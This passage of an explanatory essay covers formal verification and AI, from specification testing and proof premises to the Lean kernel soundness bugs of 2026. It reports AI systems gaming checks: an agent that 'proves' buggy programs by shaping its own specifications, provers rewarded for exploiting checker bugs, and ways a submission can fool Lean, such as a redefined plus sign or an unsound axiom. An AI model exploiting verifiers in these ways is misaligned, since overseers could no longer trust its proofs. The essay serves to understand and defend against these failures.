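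Both readings fit the evidence, but the test reveals little about the theorem itself. The agent's tools checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design already makes rare in ordinary code, and not for files that decompressed to the wrong data. The case is better evidence of where faults remain than of how many the proofs prevented.

### Testing a specification

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. In their example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the postcondition only requires a result of at least zero. For the list 5, 3, 7, it accepts both the correct answer, 7, and an incorrect one, 0. Testing only correct outputs would have missed this fault. It would also miss the fault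 in the three theorems about strings, which accept both the correct answer, −1, and DeepSeek's answer, 3.

Another approach is to write deliberately wrong programs and count how many the specification rejects. For sorting, these might include one that returns the list unchanged, one that sorts it but drops duplicates, and one that returns an empty list. "The output is in order" rejects only the first, while the version with `multiset` rejects all three. A specification that rejects every wrong program may still miss mistakes that nobody thought to include. Lahiri used this method on Python tasks, choosing the specification that rejected the most wrong programs for each task. Of the 116 specifications that remained after further tests, 13 specified only the type of value the program should return, such as a list or a number.

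A consistency check tests for preconditions that no input can meet. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for Rust programs. After verifying a program, the system adds the postcondition `false` and verifies it again. No output can satisfy `false`, so verification should fail. If it still succeeds, no input meets the preconditions and the original success was meaningless. This test doesn't catch a postcondition that is always true, because adding `false` still makes verification fail.

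None of these methods can detect a requirement that nobody had in mind when choosing the tests. To find one, someone who knows what the software is for has to understand what the specification allows.

### Summaries that people can read

Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool to help with this for cloud access policies. In their example, a musician wants to make only certain songs and lyrics public. The policy is hard to follow because it allows access to everything and then denies access to everything except two groups of files.

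PolicySummarizer first derives an exact pattern for the names of all the files that the policy makes accessible. For the musician's policy, this pattern is more than 4,000 characters long. A language model then shortens it to one that names the two groups of files. Because the model might change the meaning, a conventional program counts the names that match each pattern, up to a fixed length, and calculates their similarity:

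$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ is the set of names that match the exact pattern, and $B$ is the set of names that match the short one. The score is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1. If the score is below a threshold the user chooses, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

A threshold below 1 can let a wrong summary through. If the policy exposes 100 files and the short pattern matches those and five others, the score is about 0.95, so a user with a threshold of 0.9 would see a summary that is wrong about five files. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews.

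Forty-one graduate students and software engineers took part in a test of PolicySummarizer. In the hardest task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed the files that people could no longer access. The two versions looked different but had the same effect, so the right answer was "none". Sixteen participants (39%) got this right with only the policy's code, and 38 (93%) got it right with PolicySummarizer.

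Every participant tried the code first and then repeated the task with the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem twice. The researchers estimated from another task that people would correct about half of their wrong answers just by looking a second time. That would give 28 or 29 right answers instead of 38, although the rate could differ between tasks. The study also covered only two scenarios. It tested whether people could tell what a policy allows, and a company must still decide whether the policy should allow it.

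### The case against verification, and a reply

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read its proof, use the result and connect it with other work. They argued that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof that a program meets its specification.

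Two of their objections concern the specification. People begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must also be informal, and no proof can cover it. Real specifications are also long and change constantly. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, and specifications for operating systems filled volumes, yet "no one believes that they are complete". A programmer who saw the message "VERIFIED" still wouldn't know how far to trust the program or what would happen beyond its limits.

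Some readers agreed. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters about the paper, Richard Hill of the market research firm A.C. Nielsen wrote that mistakes in specifications were far more serious than programming bugs. Neither tests nor proofs could find them, since the program met its specification, and correcting them often meant rewriting much of the system. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, pointed out that a formal specification is much like a program and open to the same errors, so a verifier could only show that two versions of the same idea agreed.

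The paper was too pessimistic about the technology. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never approve a real-life program, but Tan reports that Microsoft and Amazon now use verification. Proof checkers also remove the need for people to read the proof, so people can concentrate on scrutinizing the specification the way mathematicians scrutinize a theorem. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later said that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions about verification.

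A good reply to Turner is that comparing two versions of an idea is useful, because a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and writing the second can expose gaps in the first. *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS* gives an example from a task about moving across a grid. A model had written a theorem requiring the answer to stay the same when a coordinate changed from positive to negative. GPT-4o's program violated the theorem, which revealed a mismatch nobody had noticed, since the task description allowed only positive coordinates. The author concluded that somebody should either restrict the theorem or extend the description.

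The comparison works only if the two versions are independent, as De Millo and colleagues insisted. If a programmer adjusts the specification to suit the program, their agreement is little evidence that the program is correct. Lahiri's experiment shows the danger of letting one AI agent control both. The agent had to translate Python programs and their specifications into Dafny and prove that they matched. Half of the 206 programs were correct and half had known bugs. When the agent did everything in one go, it "proved" 98% of the buggy programs, the same rate as for the correct ones.

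Lahiri then split the work into stages, so that the agent translated each program without seeing what it would later have to prove and couldn't alter the translation during the proof. The system could also prove that a program was wrong. It now reached a verdict on only 128 of the 206 programs, but 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of the remaining errors came from preconditions the model had written incorrectly.

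## When is a proved statement true of the world?

Even if the company's leave rules are complete, the translation is faithful and the proof is correct, the employee can still get the wrong answer. If someone in payroll has typed her 32 weekly hours as 23, the premises contain $h = 23$. Since 23 is less than 30, the second rule gives $d = 10$, and the checker rightly accepts the proof because 10 days follows from the premises. But she works 32 hours, so she is entitled to 20 days.

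### Three relations

Geometry has a well-known case of the same problem. Euclid's axioms imply that a triangle's angles add up to 180°. This is true in the infinite flat plane, an abstract structure in which those axioms hold, but false of large triangles on the Earth's surface. Someone who walks from the North Pole to the equator, follows it a quarter of the way around the globe and walks back to the pole traces a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270°. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that the Greeks knew the Earth was round and still based their geometry on flat planes. Their theorems work well for a field, where the curvature is too small to matter.

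| Relation | Triangles | Leave | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 180° follows from Euclid's axioms | 10 days follows from the rules and $h = 23$ | Run a proof checker |
| True in a structure | 180° is true in the flat plane | 10 days is true in an imaginary company where she works 23 hours | Do the mathematics |
| True of the world | 180° is false of a large triangle on Earth | 10 days is false | Look |

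A sound checker establishes only that a statement follows from its premises. To conclude that the statement is true of the world, somebody also has to know that the premises are:

$$T \models S \ \text{ and } \ T \text{ is true of the world} \;\Longrightarrow\; S \text{ is true of the world}$$

False premises can lead to a true conclusion. If payroll had typed 35 hours instead of 32, the system would still have proved the correct answer of 20 days. A run of correct answers is therefore weak evidence that the records behind them are right.

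Premises can also become false after somebody has checked them. Suppose the company raises the full entitlement from 20 days to 22 on 1 January, and nobody updates the chatbot's rules. The proof of "20 days" still passes the check in January, but the answer is no longer true. The company could give each rule an expiry date and have the chatbot abstain after that date, but this wouldn't help if the policy changed before then.

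A consistency test doesn't catch either mistake, because premises can be consistent and still be false. Comparing two records sometimes catches them. If payroll lists 23 hours and her timesheets list 32, a program can detect the contradiction, but it can't determine which record is wrong. If somebody copied the timesheets from payroll, both will show the same wrong number.

### How EG-VAR gets its premises

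A system can at least ensure that its premises come from a record and not from a language model's memory. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, a research system that does this for questions about tables. Suppose a user asks whether Egypt or Yemen has the larger population. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model requests the two population figures. A conventional program looks them up and records the query, the table and the result. Ren calls this record an attestation.
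2. The program writes each result into a Lean file as an axiom, such as "the population cell in Egypt's row contains this number".
3. Further axioms, called lifts, connect cells to the world. A lift for this table turns a number in the population column into a claim about the population of the country named in that row. Lifts are prepared once for each table, and this one has 63.
4. The model proposes an answer and a proof, and Lean's kernel checks them. If the kernel accepts, the system publishes the answer as VERIFIED. If not, the model sees the error message and tries again, and when it runs out of attempts the system returns ABSTAIN.

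The model can't add axioms, because the program inserts the model's text only where the formal question and the proof belong. It also can't prove one answer and report another, because the formal question requires an answer paired with a proof about that answer, and the system publishes the answer from the pair that the kernel accepted.

EG-VAR also grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A proof can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion that rests on a plausible premise can't be graded as verified. An auditor can later match each attestation behind an answer to a recorded lookup.

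The system abstains whenever the lifts don't cover a question. One question required the sum of the largest few values in a column, but the table had no lift for that operation, so the kernel rejected every proof and EG-VAR abstained. An ordinary model with the same tools ran a related calculation and gave an answer that happened to match the benchmark's. Ren accepts losing the point because abstaining lets the user see the failure.

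### How well it works

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 table questions from TableBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second test, Ren changed one or two cells in each table, some drastically and some by only 10 to 25%, so that the tables contradicted what a model would remember. An answer in this test counted as correct if it matched the altered table.

| Method | Original tables, Sonnet (of 120) | Altered tables, Sonnet (of 40) | Altered tables, Haiku (of 40) |
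|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the table | 107 | 26 | 23 |
| Model with lookup and calculation tools | 113 | 34 | 40 |
| Same, with tools limited to a list for each table | 114 | 34 | 40 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 40 | 40 |

EG-VAR got a perfect score on the original tables, but it received a correct formal version of each question in advance, while the other methods received only the English. This accounts for at least one of the six questions that separate it from the best alternative. For "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?", the benchmark's expected answer was the date, 27 November 1954, and the ordinary model gave the time of day, 08:36. Other differences were plain errors, such as counting four parties with more than 10% of the vote when there were three. The perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the lost point described above, since Ren describes that question as part of the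 same test.

On the altered tables, Sonnet's six failures with the tools all concerned country populations or the economies of European cities. Haiku, a weaker model, had none. Ren had predicted failures in at least three of five subjects but found them in only one, and then designed the set with smaller changes. The results show that a strong model sometimes overrides a table, but they don't show that it does so often.

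When Sonnet also had to translate the 120 original questions, 101 answers matched the benchmark, 11 disagreed with it and 8 questions went unanswered. Ren attributes five of the disagreements to ambiguous questions, two to mistakes in the benchmark and four to mistranslation. In one of those four, the user wanted the average value of the top five oil and gas companies, but the system proved the average for all the oil and gas companies in the table. Ren gives an error rate of 3.3% for Sonnet and 1.7% for the larger model Opus. But Opus reran only the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or failed to finish, so the lower figure excludes any new errors it might have made on the other 111.

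### Verified, and false

In one altered table, Ren changed Egypt's population from about 85 million to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. With the tools, Sonnet looked up both numbers, got 12 and 25,252,000, and still answered "Egypt" in all three runs. It did so even when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered "Yemen" every time, with a valid proof and the label VERIFIED.

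The test measures whether the system follows its source, so it rightly scores EG-VAR's answer as a success. But Egypt has far more people than Yemen, so the answer that the test marks as an error is actually true.

The attested statement that the cell contains 12 is true, but the lift turns it into the false claim that Egypt has 12 inhabitants. A lift therefore assumes both that the table is accurate and that somebody has understood its columns. Ren calls the lifts "audited", but for these tests one language model drafted them, another reviewed them and Lean confirmed that they were well formed. Ren looked for recurring faults but didn't edit individual entries.

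Strictly, Lean proves only that there is evidence graded "verified" for the claim that Yemen has more people, not that the claim is true. This distinction is useful inside the system because two sources that contradict each other then produce conflicting evidence instead of a logical contradiction, from which anything could be proved. A user who sees only "Yemen" and "VERIFIED" won't notice the distinction. The answer "This table gives Yemen the larger population" would be safer and also true.

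An attestation establishes that a particular program ran a particular query on a particular source and got a particular result, provided that the program is trustworthy. The source could still be wrong, because whoever filled in the table may have mismeasured, mistyped or failed to update the figure. Ren acknowledges this limit and excludes corrupted source data from the guarantee. In the leave example, EG-VAR would attest only that payroll returned 23 hours.

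Following the source is still often better. If the table is newer than the model's training data, a model that relies on its memory will be wrong. An auditor who wants to know what payroll has on file needs the 23, not a plausible correction. But when the source and the model's memory conflict, the proof can't show which is right. That takes more evidence from the world, such as a second census or a conversation with the employee's manager.

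### A false theorem about the Higgs field

Physicists also derive conclusions from premises that may not be true of nature. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. In the standard theory, the field consists of one "doublet", a pair of complex numbers at each point in space, and a popular extension adds a second. The potential $V$ gives the energy for each choice of values. The extended model is stable only if $V$ never falls below some number $c$. Otherwise there would be no state of lowest energy.

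*Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a test for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith set out to add the test to a library of formal physics, expecting a routine job, but found that the test was wrong (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

The potential can be written as

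$$V = K\,J_2(\mathbf{k}) + K^2 J_4(\mathbf{k})$$

where $K \ge 0$ measures the overall size of the fields and $\mathbf{k}$, a vector of length at most 1, describes how the two doublets relate to each other. The 2006 paper treated the potential as stable exactly when every $\mathbf{k}$ meets one of two conditions: $J_4$ is positive, or $J_4$ is zero and $J_2$ isn't negative. This is plausible. For a fixed $\mathbf{k}$ with positive $J_4$, the $K^2$ term eventually outweighs the other and stops $V$ from falling for ever. If $J_4$ is zero, only $K J_2$ remains, and it can't fall if $J_2$ isn't negative.

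The argument gives every $\mathbf{k}$ a floor of its own, but stability requires one floor for all of them. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2 = k_2$ and $J_4 = (1 - k_1)^2$. It passes the 2006 test, because $J_4$ is zero only when $k_1 = 1$, which forces $k_2$ to be zero as well. Now take $k_1 = \cos\theta$, $k_2 = -\sin\theta$ and $k_3 = 0$. The lowest value that $V$ reaches for a given angle is

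$$-\frac{J_2^2}{4J_4} = -\frac{1}{4\tan^2(\theta/2)}$$

At 10° this is about −33, at 1° about −3,300 and at 0.1° about −328,000. At exactly 0° the potential is zero for every $K$, but a small enough nonzero angle makes it lower than any proposed lower bound.

Lean's kernel confirmed that this potential is unstable yet passes the test. The paper's main theorem restates the test, so it is false too, although Tooby-Smith didn't formalize that step. He also proved a correct version, which requires a single number $c \ge 0$ such that, for every $\mathbf{k}$, $J_4 \ge 0$, and $J_2^2 \le 4cJ_4$ wherever $J_2$ is negative. He expects little damage to later work, because the error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the $J_4$ part. The 2006 paper's reference list now includes his paper.

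The formal check showed that a published conclusion didn't follow from its premises, which twenty years of citations hadn't revealed. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first substantial error found in a physics paper this way. The corrected theorem sorts versions of the model into stable and unstable ones, but it doesn't show that nature has a second doublet. The model predicts five Higgs particles, and experiments have confirmed one. Proofs in the library, Physlib, take a physicist's starting assumptions as given, so a proof about the model would remain valid even if experiments ruled the model out.

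### Models and moonrise

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The officers assessing the report were sceptical, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) uses the incident to argue that proving the software correct wouldn't have prevented the alarm, since its designers hadn't thought of the moon.

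Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, describes a model that sits between a computer and the world. To be usable, the model must leave out most of the world. A program and its specification are both written in the model's terms, so a proof that they agree does not show that the model fits the world. Simulations have the same limitation, because programmers build them from the same model. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the relation between model and world, and he wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

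His smaller examples are closer to the leave chatbot. Traffic lights that sense cars by their metal may never detect a bicycle. The lights follow their rules perfectly, but the designers' model of traffic leaves out bicycles.

Smith thought proofs had some use, and he accepted that some areas, such as warehouse inventories, are regular enough to model fairly well. A leave policy is even easier to model, because the company decides what counts as full entitlement. But the company can't decide how many hours somebody works, so facts like that have to come from outside the policy.

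### Fetzer and his critics

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that "program" has two meanings. It can mean an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about, or a physical process running on a machine, which depends on causes such as the state of the memory chips. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how the physical process will behave, even in theory.

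In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They added that people had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware designs.

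Fetzer answered that he had found the promise in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. A proof about a chip's design is still not conclusive about the physical chip in the computer. He denied having called verification useless, and objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

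The best reply to Fetzer accepts his distinction between a mathematical model and the physical world but not his pessimism about verification. Paulson, a computer scientist who has long worked on proof assistants, observes that physicists routinely prove theorems about models and then use them to predict eclipses. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing. The developers of seL4, a fully verified kernel (the core of an operating system), still test the code they assumed to be correct in their proofs, the system's speed, and whether its functions do what people intended. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, answers the claim that program verification is impossible by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine. He adds that a program always comes with a context of use, which may be unstated.

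Testing can't replace proof either. In Paulson's example, a short drive tells an experienced motorist a lot about how a car will handle on other roads, because most machines behave similarly in similar conditions. But software can fail under one very specific condition, like a car that drives well but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof can rule out such a failure within the model, and tests can show whether the model resembles the machine.

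Fetzer and his critics mostly agreed on the substance. The careful researchers of 1989 could fairly complain that he was attacking a straw man, but a company that describes a checked answer as "definitively true" in its documentation is making the kind of promise he was criticizing.

### Bridges

Some researchers hope to prove that powerful AI systems will behave safely. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about what such systems do in the physical world are out of reach. He thought people might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the systems' behaviour over short periods.

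Supporters of formal methods reply that engineers have built many bridges that lasted for centuries without ever proving that a bridge will stand. Engineers rely on design rules, tables of tested materials and a good idea of where their equations apply. A program like Lean could certify that a design follows all the rules, and anyone could recheck the certificate without trusting the designer. The evidence that a bridge built to those rules will stand would come from the testing behind them.

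That answer is strong for ordinary engineering but weaker for the case that most worries Dickson's opponents, an AI system that works against its users. Design rules were written for people who want the bridge to stand, so a saboteur could search for a design that satisfies every rule but has a fatal flaw the rules don't cover, much as the model in Tan's thesis satisfied weak specifications with empty programs.

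Even without an adversary, the premises have to cover whatever actually happens. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have covered a collision. Proving that the ship would keep its power would have required premises about its generators, and premises taken from a circuit diagram would have assumed that the generators never fail.

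Supporters therefore propose proving limits on the probability of failure. If a ship's two generators each fail on one voyage in 1,000, and the failures are independent, Lean could check a proof that both fail on one voyage in a million. But dirty fuel can stop both generators at once, just as one ambiguous sentence can cause errors in several translating models. Engineers would have to inspect ships to learn about the fuel.

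## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture, and over the next two months its developers fixed several more faults that could have let it accept a false proof. AI models helped find many of them.

An unsound checker can accept a statement that doesn't follow from the premises, so its acceptance may show only that somebody found a bug.

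### One false proof is enough

The usual sign of a soundness bug is a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't have a proof. From there, any other statement is one step away, as this legitimate theorem shows:

```lean
theorem anything (d : Nat) (oops : False) : d = 25 := oops.elim
```

The theorem states that if `False` held, the employee would get 25 days' leave. Its proof is a function that turns any proof of `False` into a proof of 25 days' leave. `False` should have no proofs, so the function has no cases to cover. The same construction works for any conclusion, so if a bug allows a proof of `False`, it becomes possible to prove 25 days' leave or any other statement.

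A fault in an obscure part of the kernel can therefore affect proofs in every subject. Earlier proofs that didn't exploit the fault remain valid, and a corrected kernel will still accept them.

### What an accepted proof relies on

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to count. For a Lean proof, it has up to six parts:

| Part | What has to be true | How it could fail |
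|---|---|---|
| Logic | The rules never allow a proof of `False` | The rules have a design flaw |
| Kernel | The program applies the rules correctly | A check is missing |
| Arithmetic library and runtime | The kernel's calculations and memory are reliable | A rare calculation comes out wrong |
| Compiler, if the proof uses compiled computation | Compiled code agrees with the logical definitions | The two give different results |
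| Program that compares statements | The proved theorem is the one the user asked for | The submission changes a definition |
| Operating system and hardware | The computer runs all of this as written | A memory chip is faulty |

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) cites his earlier proof that Lean's logical rules are consistent if standard set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. After that proof, Lean 4 added features that significantly changed the theory, so the proof no longer applies directly, although later work covers some of the changes.

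The kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count, but it relies on other code, including GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers. According to Lean's August release notes (2026), GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. The kernel also depends on Lean's runtime, where kirancodes.me reported a memory fault after the lean-zip experiment.

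### Compiled computation

When Lean runs a calculation as compiled code, the kernel accepts the result as an axiom, so the compiler must also be trusted. Yang and colleagues allowed this in the audit that all 635 proofs passed. All 438 of DeepSeek's proofs also passed a strict audit that disallowed it, as did 186 of Kimina's 197. The 11 that failed were the only proofs that used compiled computation.

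Those eleven proofs may still be correct, but a user who accepts them has to trust more software and can't verify them with an independent checker, because external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled computation as generally trustworthy inside certain built-in tactics, where the extra code is fixed and vetted. Someone who uses compiled computation directly also has to trust that the fast code in every library matches its logical definition.

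One such claim was false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a fault that the security company found while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while its compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty.

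The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the blue ticks that mark a finished proof. The theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, but the same contradiction could also have been used to prove it false.

The kernel worked correctly, but it used an axiom that was false. A user could have noticed this by running `#print axioms`, which listed the axiom next to the three standard ones, but not by looking only at the ticks. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days.

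### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

The trouble in July 2026 began with a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where such programs already had more direct ways to cheat.

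Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the kernel and a week-old version of Chris Bailey's independent checker, nanoda, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

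Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in a postmortem that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It involved nested types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary version omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked the value the user had given it. The fix adds the missing check.

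Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the old version had an unrelated fault. It failed to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean report. In the Collatz file, the part that Lean's kernel did not check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find this bug had recently become available.

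More faults followed. The notes for the 10 August release, from Lean (2026), list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Later that month the developers fixed three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and drew further conclusions from them, so its answer to one comparison could depend on which comparisons came before.
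- It sometimes failed to reject a badly formed expression, and then skipped a rule about what may be extracted from a proof.
- A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory.

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 helped people find seven bugs in its kernel. Carneiro writes that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because people kept reporting unsoundness in Rocq, whose many features interact in complicated ways. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its history. Lean 4's kernel then gained built-in arithmetic for large numbers, nested types and a faster way to extract parts of a structure. Each addition was involved in at least one of the faults that came to light in the summer of 2026.

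### Why models find what users miss

Honest users are unlikely to trigger these bugs. In the Collatz case, Lean's front end would have caught the bad definition, so somebody had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. According to the September release notes from Lean (2026), Selsam's three faults also require deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source.

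That reassures a mathematician checking her own work, but not someone whose proofs all come from an untrusted AI prover. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

A model can learn to exploit a bug in the proof checker without any ill intent. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, explains that a model trained by reinforcement learning can find a bug by trying millions of things at random, then learn to repeat what worked. Suppose one attempted proof in 10 million triggers a bug. A person who submits 10,000 proofs in a lifetime has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A training run with 100 million attempts would trigger it about ten times, and each time the model would receive the reward for a correct proof.

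Rute's example is a bug that a DeepSeek prover had exploited. The prover's proof used only everyday tactics, but the bug made Lean skip the theorem without passing it to the kernel. In the same discussion, the user GasStationManager pointed out that a checker used in training determines what the model learns, so a model rewarded for such "proofs" will keep producing them instead of learning to prove theorems.

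The DeepSeek case is better evidence for this danger than the bugs of 2026. Hulin and Selsam reported real faults, but Lean's developers say Selsam's came from adversarial testing, in which people told models to look for weaknesses. That shows what current models can find when asked. After Selsam's report, an OpenAI agent turned the fault in the kernel's record of earlier comparisons into two distinct exploits.

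### Comparing the statement with a trusted file

A submission can also mislead without any bug in the kernel. Rute points out that a Lean file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication. Lean will then accept "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under that definition, and the usual tools will display the statement as if nothing were wrong.

Comparator, the tool that checks a submission against a trusted challenge file, guards against this. The Lean Focused Research Organisation developed it with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions for AI systems. According to Lean's *Comparator*, it takes these steps:

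1. It builds the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to stop harmful code from affecting anything else.
2. It exports both to a plain format.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It has Lean's kernel check the exported proof again.

The redefined plus sign would fail at step 3, and Trail of Bits' extra axiom at step 4. The DeepSeek trick would also fail, because the exported submission has to contain the theorem.

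The Collatz exploit passed all five steps. Comparator relies on the kernel being correct, but if users also have nanoda check the proof, at least one of the two must be correct. Comparator also relies on the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and its instructions include a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

Some challenges require the solver to fill in an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge about whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true might require a statement equivalent to it, with the intention that the solver will fill in "true" or "false". But the solver could fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. Comparator would accept this, so its developers require an additional check of every filled-in answer, possibly by a person.

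Thorough checking also takes time. Bailey argued in the discussion of Rute's proposal that rechecking everything a proof depends on suits a high-profile result but is too slow for an AI training loop. Yet a model would learn to exploit a bug during training. One compromise would be to run a quick check on every attempt and a full check only on those that pass, since no others would earn a reward.

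### Two checkers

Suppose Lean's kernel and nanoda each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply these rates and conclude that only one false proof in a million gets past both. But the correct formula is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ means that the kernel accepts a false proof, $B$ means that nanoda accepts it, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that nanoda accepts a false proof that the kernel has already accepted. Multiplying the two separate rates is valid only if the kernel's mistake makes nanoda's no more likely. If half of the false proofs that fool the kernel also fool nanoda, the combined rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times as high as one in a million.

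The bugs of 2026 show how much the overlap varies:

| Fault in Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Didn't share it, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz file because of another fault | Shared it |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Badly formed expression not rejected | Accepted the false proof too | Probably didn't share it |
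| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Unaffected | Not reported |

Lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, shared the July fault because its code for such types was ported from the official kernel. It is also written in Lean, so it needs Lean's runtime, whereas nanoda doesn't. But nanoda, though written separately in another language, accepted the same false proof as the kernel in one case. Separately written checkers can share a mistake because their programmers may work from the same design and overlook the same problem.

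The risk is higher with an adversary, because the figure of one in 1,000 applies to false proofs drawn at random, and an adversary searches for one that passes both checkers. If such a file exists and the adversary finds it, both checkers will accept it every time. The Collatz file exploited two faults even though they were unrelated. It could carry anything in the parameter that the kernel left unchecked, including whatever would fool nanoda.

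Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel still helps, because an attacker needs a fault in each kernel and a way to combine the faults. De Moura drew this conclusion from the Collatz case, but argued that users need the current version of both kernels.

Adding checkers helps less if they are related. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reports results for 19 programs on a test based on the July bug. Fifteen rejected the bad input, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and two gave no verdict. The two that accepted it were an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking any proofs. But the 15 include two versions of the official kernel, and several others have names, such as "sokonanoda" and "still-nanoda", that suggest they descend from nanoda.

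### Updating and rechecking

A version of nanoda only a week newer would have rejected the Collatz file, so updating the checker promptly is an easy defence. But a team that keeps all its software at fixed versions, as Ryan and colleagues did in their Coq experiment, also keeps any bugs in those versions.

A company can store its exported proofs and recheck them with each new kernel, while keeping the original versions for the record. If a new kernel rejects a proof that an old one accepted, the company should find out why before anyone relies on that proof again.

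Updates also carry a risk. A Hacker News commenter discussing the Collatz case expected models to try tampering with the copy of a checker that users download, and thought this would be much more common than exploiting soundness bugs. This is speculation, but a user who installs each new version on the day it appears has to trust whoever supplies it.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Carneiro says testing alone isn't enough to find soundness bugs, because they tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. A more ambitious approach is to prove that the checker is correct.

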